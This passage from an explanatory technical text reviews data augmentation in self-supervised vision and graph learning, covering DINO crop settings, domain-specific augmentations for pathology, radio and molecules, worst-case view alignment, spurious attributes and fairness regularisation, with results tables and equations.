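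| Global views | 4 views in total | 6 in total | 8 in total | 10 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53.06% | 58.65% | 64.46% | 68.97% |
| Two | 72.26% | 73.07% | 74.24% | 74.06% |
| Four | – | 73.68% | 73.94% | 75.08% |

With four crops in total, replacing one local crop with a second global crop raised accuracy by 19 points, a larger effect than any change in colour distortion strength had in the SimCLR experiments. The share of global crops in training cannot explain this, because accuracy was 21 points higher with two global crops out of ten than with one out of four, even though the share was smaller. The reason could be that the loss then compares two large crops with each other, or that the average $\mu$ becomes a less random target.

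### What recent models use

Although crops alone can be enough, the strongest vision models have kept most of the older alterations. According to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), DINOv2 and DINOv3 make their views with resized crops, flips, colour distortion, blur and solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixels. These models therefore learn from views that a camera would not normally produce.

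Specialised models often copy the recipe with small changes. *StainNet* (2025) applies it to stained tissue samples, and *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) to microscope images of cells:

| Model | Large crops | Small crops | Other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 method on ImageNet (Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues) | 32–100% | 5–32% | Flips, colour distortion, greyscale, blur, solarisation |
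| StainNet | 40–100% | 5–40% | Flips, colour distortion, greyscale, blur, solarisation |
| Cell segmentation | 32–100% | 5–32% | Flips, brightness and contrast, rare blur, solarisation |

These minimum crop sizes are not directly comparable with the best ones that Wang and colleagues found. Next to those, a minimum of 32% for large crops looks mild and one of 5% for small crops looks strong, but SimCLR can pair two tiny crops that show unrelated parts of an image, whereas DINOv3 matches each small crop only to large ones. A small crop of a dog's ear, for example, has to match a view that usually shows much more of the dog.

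The recipes are evidence of what works, but some of the alterations in them may be unnecessary. Developers may keep an alteration only because nobody has tested the model without it. The cell segmentation model provides one relevant test. When its developers went on to train the network with labels, they used only slight brightness changes and inversion, because stronger alterations lowered accuracy. As with SimCLR, the best augmentation for learning without labels differed from the best one for learning with them.

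A loss that works with one set of views may not work with another. Balestriero and LeCun designed their method to prevent collapse without special adjustments, and on images it trained stably with about 50 architectures. However, *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) reports that the method often collapsed on time series with the augmentations commonly used for such data, while two other methods remained stable. The researchers had to build new views for the method, using wavelets to split each signal into slow trends and fine detail before perturbing the signal.

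## Studies of use in other domains and across groups

The usual crops and colour changes come from work on photographs of everyday objects. In other kinds of data, the same changes can erase information that a task needs. They can also give worse results for some groups of people or images than for others, although a poor result for one group may come from the data instead.

### Tissue samples and cells

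Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours differ between laboratories even when the tissue is alike. An encoder that ignores these differences should work better in a new hospital. *A Contrastive Learning Framework for Label-Efficient Gastric Cancer Detection* (2026) gives this reason for distorting colours when training on stomach tissue. It also turns each view grey with probability 0.2, so 36% of positive pairs contain at least one grey view, and the encoder cannot use hue to match those pairs.

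Colour distortion alters the differences in staining between laboratories, but it also alters how strongly tissue appears to take up a stain, which a pathologist may need for the diagnosis. Which effect is larger depends on the stain and the task, and measuring it would require comparing encoders trained with and without colour distortion. Cropping carries a similar risk, since a crop can leave out the tumour.

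Altering only part of the image can limit the damage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), on segmenting tissue images, can restrict its augmentations to the background, which keeps the tissue's shape intact. But the tissue's staining then also stays the same in both views, so a function that detects a laboratory's dye would have an eigenvalue near 1, and the encoder might well learn it.

Bendidi and colleagues, who had found that augmentations help some classes of photographs and hurt others, also trained encoders on microscope images of cells. They report that the choice of augmentations affected performance on later tasks more than it did with photographs, and that results improved greatly when biology experts chose them. A likely reason is that classes of cells differ only subtly, so even a mild augmentation can hide the difference.

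### Radio signals

A receiver with several antennas can estimate the direction of a transmitter, because the signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different time. Kanu, Eshaghbeigi and Abou-Zeid (2025), in *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning*, trained MoCo on recordings from four antennas, which they turned to angles between −70 and 70 degrees. They then froze the encoder and trained a small network on its features to estimate the angle. They tried two augmentations, one at a time. Antenna dropout silences randomly chosen antennas, and zero masking blanks out random stretches of the signal:

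| Augmentation | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 30.43° |
| Antenna dropout | 8.94° |
| Zero masking | 7.43° |

The angle in this task depends on differences between antennas, and antenna dropout usually preserves some of them. If each of the four antennas drops out with probability 0.2, at least two remain in 97% of views, and the difference between them still carries information about the angle. Zero masking leaves these differences intact wherever the signal remains. Noise that shifted the timing of each antenna separately would probably do more harm, because it would change the differences.

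The result without augmentation is a weak baseline. If the angles were evenly spread, always guessing zero would give an error of about 35 degrees. Without augmentation, every function has eigenvalue 1, so the loss does not favour the angle. In another test, an encoder with random weights had an error of only 8.93 degrees with a two-layer network on top. MoCo with both augmentations reached 4.28 degrees with two layers on top and 7.92 with one.

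Kanu and colleagues don't say how many layers they used when testing the augmentations separately, so the comparison with random weights is rough. Still, most of the improvement from 30.43 degrees seems to come from avoiding the damage that training without augmentation does. The improvement over random weights is much smaller.

The features also reached 99.38% accuracy on a second task, identifying how the signal encodes its data, compared with 92.16% for random weights. Augmentation therefore left enough information for both tasks. But all the recordings came from the same equipment, so these results may not carry over to other receivers or surroundings.

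### Molecules and other graphs

Many contrastive methods for graphs make views by deleting random nodes or edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Deleting a bond may make no difference to the molecule's class, but if it breaks up the group of atoms that makes the molecule harmful, the view no longer reflects that class.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Preserving Augmentation for Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning*, prove how harmful this can be in an artificial example. Every graph starts with a random network. Graphs in one class also contain a "house" of five nodes and six edges, while graphs in the other contain a ring of five nodes with probability $q$ and nothing extra otherwise. The augmentation deletes each edge with probability $p$, so at $p = 0.3$ a house survives intact in only 12% of views.

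The theorem concerns an idealised encoder that sorts graphs into at most two clusters by their number of cycles. If $p$ is above 0.3, the error on the later task approaches $q/2$ as the unlabelled dataset grows. If the classes are equally common, this is the error of a classifier that mistakes every ring for a house. If the augmentation never deletes an edge of the house, the error approaches zero. This augmentation can still delete edges of the ring, so its designer must know which pattern defines the class.

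For real graphs, Chen, Ni and colleagues use a small number of labels, usually 50, to find such patterns. They train a classifier on the labelled graphs, then train a second network to pick out a small part of each graph that is enough for the classifier to name the class. The augmentation leaves this part alone and alters the rest. They compared it with random deletion on several datasets, including MUTAG, a collection of molecules. The figures are accuracies with their spread over ten runs:

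| Dataset and alteration | Random | Sparing the chosen part |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, deleting nodes | 80.3% ± 3.0 | 86.0% ± 2.0 |
| MUTAG, deleting edges | 85.8% ± 2.7 | 86.1% ± 5.3 |
| Benzene, deleting nodes | 76.7% ± 4.9 | 76.5% ± 5.0 |
| PROTEINS, deleting edges | 70.2% ± 7.7 | 75.7% ± 5.5 |

Sparing the chosen part clearly helped when nodes were deleted from MUTAG graphs, but many of the other gains are smaller than the spread between runs. Unlike random deletion, the method also uses labels to design the augmentation, and those labels could account for some of the improvement.

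To address this problem, the researchers ran another experiment on MUTAG, replacing a growing share of the edges in the protected part with randomly chosen ones. The labels stayed the same, but the augmentation protected less and less of the structure that mattered for the class. Accuracy fell as the protected part became a worse explanation of the class, and it had correlations of about 0.8 with two measures of the explanation's quality. This is good evidence that the content of the protected part matters, at least for this dataset.

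Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantics to Spectrum*, try to protect the important parts of a graph without labels. They compare the features of neighbouring nodes and alter mainly the parts where the features change sharply. When they replaced this rule with random deletion and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.8% on MUTAG and from 79.6% to 75.4% on PROTEINS. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so the drop there is about nine molecules.

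The rule is based on the assumption that smooth patterns carry the meaning of a graph. This may hold for communities in a social network, but a small group of unusual atoms attached to a carbon ring is a sharp local change, and it may determine the molecule's label. The results suggest that the rule is better than random deletion on the datasets tested, but it could still delete the atoms that determine the label in a new dataset.

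### Training on the worst-aligned views

Even a suitable set of augmentations can leave some kinds of data badly served. The usual loss averages the distance between positive partners over all augmentations, so it can be low even if the encoder handles a few rare alterations poorly. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, examine what this means when later data differ from the originals. (Their method is unrelated to the ARC score for overlap.)

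They first bound the probe's error on views using the alignment of positive pairs and how close the augmentation brings images of the same class. An encoder should therefore do well on later data that resemble the views. For example, if the originals are grey digits and the augmentation colours them at random, the encoder should do well on red digits, even though no original is red.

But an encoder can have good average alignment and still give poor results on some kinds of views. Let each original be a pair of independent standard normal numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, with a label that depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The augmentation multiplies $x_2$ by a random standard normal number $\theta$. Suppose the encoder's output on a view is $x_1 + 0.05\theta x_2$. The average squared distance between positive partners is then only $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$. A probe makes no errors on data where $\theta$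 is always 0, but when $\theta$ is always 20, the output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the probe is wrong 25% of the time.

The example proves the point, but the augmentation almost never produces a value as large as 20. About 5% of views have $|\theta| > 2$, and at $\theta = 2$ the error is only about 3%. The gap therefore matters mainly when later data resemble very rare views.

The remedy is to replace the average over augmentations with the worst case:

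$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\,\sup_{A,A'}\,\lVert f(A(\bar{x})) - f(A'(\bar{x}))\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are any two transformations that the augmentation can apply. In the example, this loss is infinite unless the encoder ignores $x_2$ completely. Let $\mathcal{R}_A(h)$ be the squared error of a probe $h$ on data that have all undergone transformation $A$. For any two transformations,

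$$\left|\mathcal{R}_A(h) - \mathcal{R}_{A'}(h)\right| \le c\,\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(f)},$$

where $c$ is a constant for probes of limited size. The proof writes the difference between two squared errors as a product, one factor of which is the difference between the probe's outputs. That factor is at most $\lVert h\rVert$ times the distance between the features. Zhao and colleagues print the bound without the square root, but their proof limits an average distance, whereas $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ averages squared distances.

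The method cannot check every possible transformation, so it makes $m$ views of each image and uses the two least similar as the positive pair. The theoretical error from checking only $m$ views shrinks as $m^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of settings that the augmentation varies. With ten settings, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many views. The experiments used at most eight views, so the theorem gives little indication of how close they came to the true worst case.

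The researchers trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and tested linear probes on unaltered and randomly cropped images. To separate the effect of the worst pair from that of extra views, they also trained an encoder on the average over all pairs of four views:

| Positive pairs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, cropped | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two views, as usual | 88.81% | 86.27% | 53.12% | 48.09% |
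| Average over four views | 89.97% | 86.34% | 53.21% | 48.77% |
| Worst pair of four | 90.20% | 88.06% | 54.20% | 50.16% |
| Worst pair of eight | 90.84% | 88.96% | 55.96% | 50.85% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, averaging over four views gave most of the benefit of using the worst pair of the four. On the cropped images and on CIFAR-100, using the worst pair did clearly better than averaging.

Whether the method narrows the gap between kinds of data is less certain. On CIFAR-10, the gap between unaltered and cropped images was 2.5 points with ordinary SimCLR and 1.9 with the worst pair of eight. On CIFAR-100, it was about 5 points with both. The experiments also used a separate probe for each kind of data, whereas the theorem concerns a single probe used on all of them.

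The results on transfer from ImageNet are stronger. A MoCo encoder given 50 extra passes through ImageNet had an average accuracy of 74.21% on nine other datasets when the extra training used the worst pair of three views, compared with 72.84% when it averaged over the three views. The encoder trained on the worst pair was less accurate on ImageNet itself, at 69.80% compared with 71.37%.

### Misleading attributes

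A spurious attribute accompanies a class in most of the training data but does not define the class. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on the exceptions, and its average accuracy may hide this. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

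The data and the augmentation can cause this failure together. Suppose that an encoder represents bird type as $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_b}$ and background as $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_g}$, where $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_g$ are their eigenvalues. A probe learns only from waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The linear classifier with the widest margin between these two groups weights each feature by its size, so a waterbird on land gets a score proportional to

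$$\lambda_b - \lambda_g.$$

The probe misclassifies this bird whenever the background has the larger eigenvalue. The labelled data don't show which feature matters, and the augmentation determines which one the probe uses. With labelled examples of all four combinations, a probe on the same features could separate the birds perfectly.

*Views Can Be Deceiving* examines whether common augmentations favour the spurious attribute. Like Shen and colleagues, it used the error rates of classifiers on augmented images to estimate how often augmentation blurs the difference between two groups:

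| Dataset | Only the class differs | Only the spurious attribute differs |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% |

In every dataset, the class was harder to recognise than the spurious attribute. When this is so, the spurious attribute has the larger eigenvalue. But two kinds of bird may be harder to tell apart than water and land even in unaltered photographs, so these error rates reflect both the effect of augmentation and a difficulty already in the data.

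In the paper's experiments with SimSiam, balancing the training images across groups did not consistently help, which suggests that group imbalance may not be the main problem. Every experiment used a balanced set of labelled images for the probe. Repeating images from rare groups raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA, hardly changed it on Waterbirds, and lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with a spurious attribute. Discarding images from common groups gave similarly mixed results.

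This suggests that imbalance is not the only cause, but it doesn't prove that augmentation is another. Repeating images to balance the data adds no variety, and discarding images leaves less to learn from, so either step could cancel the benefit of balance.

The paper's remedy changes the encoder instead of the images. One view passes through the normal encoder, and the other through a copy whose smallest weights in the later layers are set to zero. The loss still requires the two outputs to agree, which discourages the encoder from relying on features that depend on those weights. With SimCLR, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.8% to 55.4% on Waterbirds and from 45.5% to 59.3% on MetaShift. Training the encoder this way requires no group labels. The encoder evidently could learn better features from the same images, but the experiment doesn't separate the two sources of the original failure.

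### Harm that comes from the data

A recent experiment isolates the effect of the data more clearly. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, created images of engraved codes, each a grid of 8 × 8 black or white squares. Every engraving also has a faint distortion that serves as its signature. The task is to find images with the same signature among images with the same code. The researchers kept the augmentations and the size of the training set fixed and varied only the number of signatures per code:

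| Signatures per code | Ordinary training | Training with the code as a known attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | – |
| 2 | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 128 | 98.7% | 98.8% |

The scores are mean average precision. With one signature per code, an encoder can match views by the code alone, so training does little to make it learn the signature. It has to distinguish images that share a code when each code has many signatures. Since the augmentations never changed, the drop from 98.7% to 15.8% comes from the data. A different augmentation, such as one that altered the code between views, might still have prevented the drop.

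This reverses the experiments by Bendidi and colleagues, which kept the photographs fixed and varied the augmentations. Most studies of groups use neither design, so they can show that features work poorly for a group but not why.

### Removing a known attribute

The right-hand column of the table comes from a method by Nicollier and colleagues that builds on the loss of Balestriero and LeCun. That loss pushes the outputs for all images, taken as a whole, towards a Gaussian distribution. Nicollier and colleagues mostly use a uniform distribution over a sphere. Either choice prevents collapse, but on the sphere, for example, the outputs for red images could still fill one half and those for blue images the other. The method therefore requires the outputs for each group to follow the chosen distribution separately.

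Let $Z$ be the outputs for all images, $Z_b$ those for images in group $b$, and $Y$ the chosen distribution. With $\mathcal{D}$ measuring the difference between two distributions and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ the distance between views of the same image, the loss is

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + w\left[(1-u)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\mathcal{D}(Z_b,Y) + u\,\mathcal{D}(Z,Y)\right].$$

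Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of groups, and $w$ and $u$ are weights between 0 and 1. The term for all images together is there because estimates for small groups are unreliable.

If every group matches $Y$ exactly, the outputs are independent of the group. The probability that an output falls in any given region is then the same for every group, so by Bayes' rule, knowing the region doesn't change the probability of any group.

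They tested the method on CelebA, with the dataset's "male" label as the attribute to remove, and on Waterbirds, with the background as the attribute. The fairness measure, equalized odds, compares how often a classifier gives the same answer for members of different groups who have the same true label. A gap of zero means equal treatment in this sense:

| Task | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, new method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
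|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | 31.4% | 6.5% | 80.1% | 75.7% |
| CelebA, "big nose" | 27.0% | 3.6% | 82.2% | 81.5% |
| Waterbirds | 52.6% | 8.1% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

The gap shrank greatly on all three tasks. Accuracy rose on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the classifier, but fell on CelebA, probably because the "male" label helps predict the others. Whether a face is attractive is a matter of opinion, so the labels themselves may be unfair in a way this measure can't detect. All the methods in each comparison used the same augmentations, so the results don't show how much of the original gap was due to augmentation.

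The guarantee also applies only to the output of the projection head, whereas the later classifier uses the encoder's features. On coloured digits, a classifier could still identify the background colour from those features 74.0% of the time, compared with 100% after ordinary training and 50% by chance. The problem was more serious for an encoder trained on CelebA from random weights. After 49 passes through the data, the gap for "attractive" was 3.2% and accuracy was 72.0%. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8%, but the gap was back at 31.7%. The encoder probably kept information that the head removed, as also happens with rotation in SimCLR.

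Stopping early avoids this, but choosing when to stop requires labels for both the attribute and the task. Training also requires a group label for every image, and the attribute must fall into distinct categories. Handling several attributes at once is harder, because the number of combinations grows quickly and some may be too rare to estimate. When the researchers treated sex and age on CelebA as four combined groups, the gap across those groups was 12.8%, close to the 13.0% they got with sex alone.
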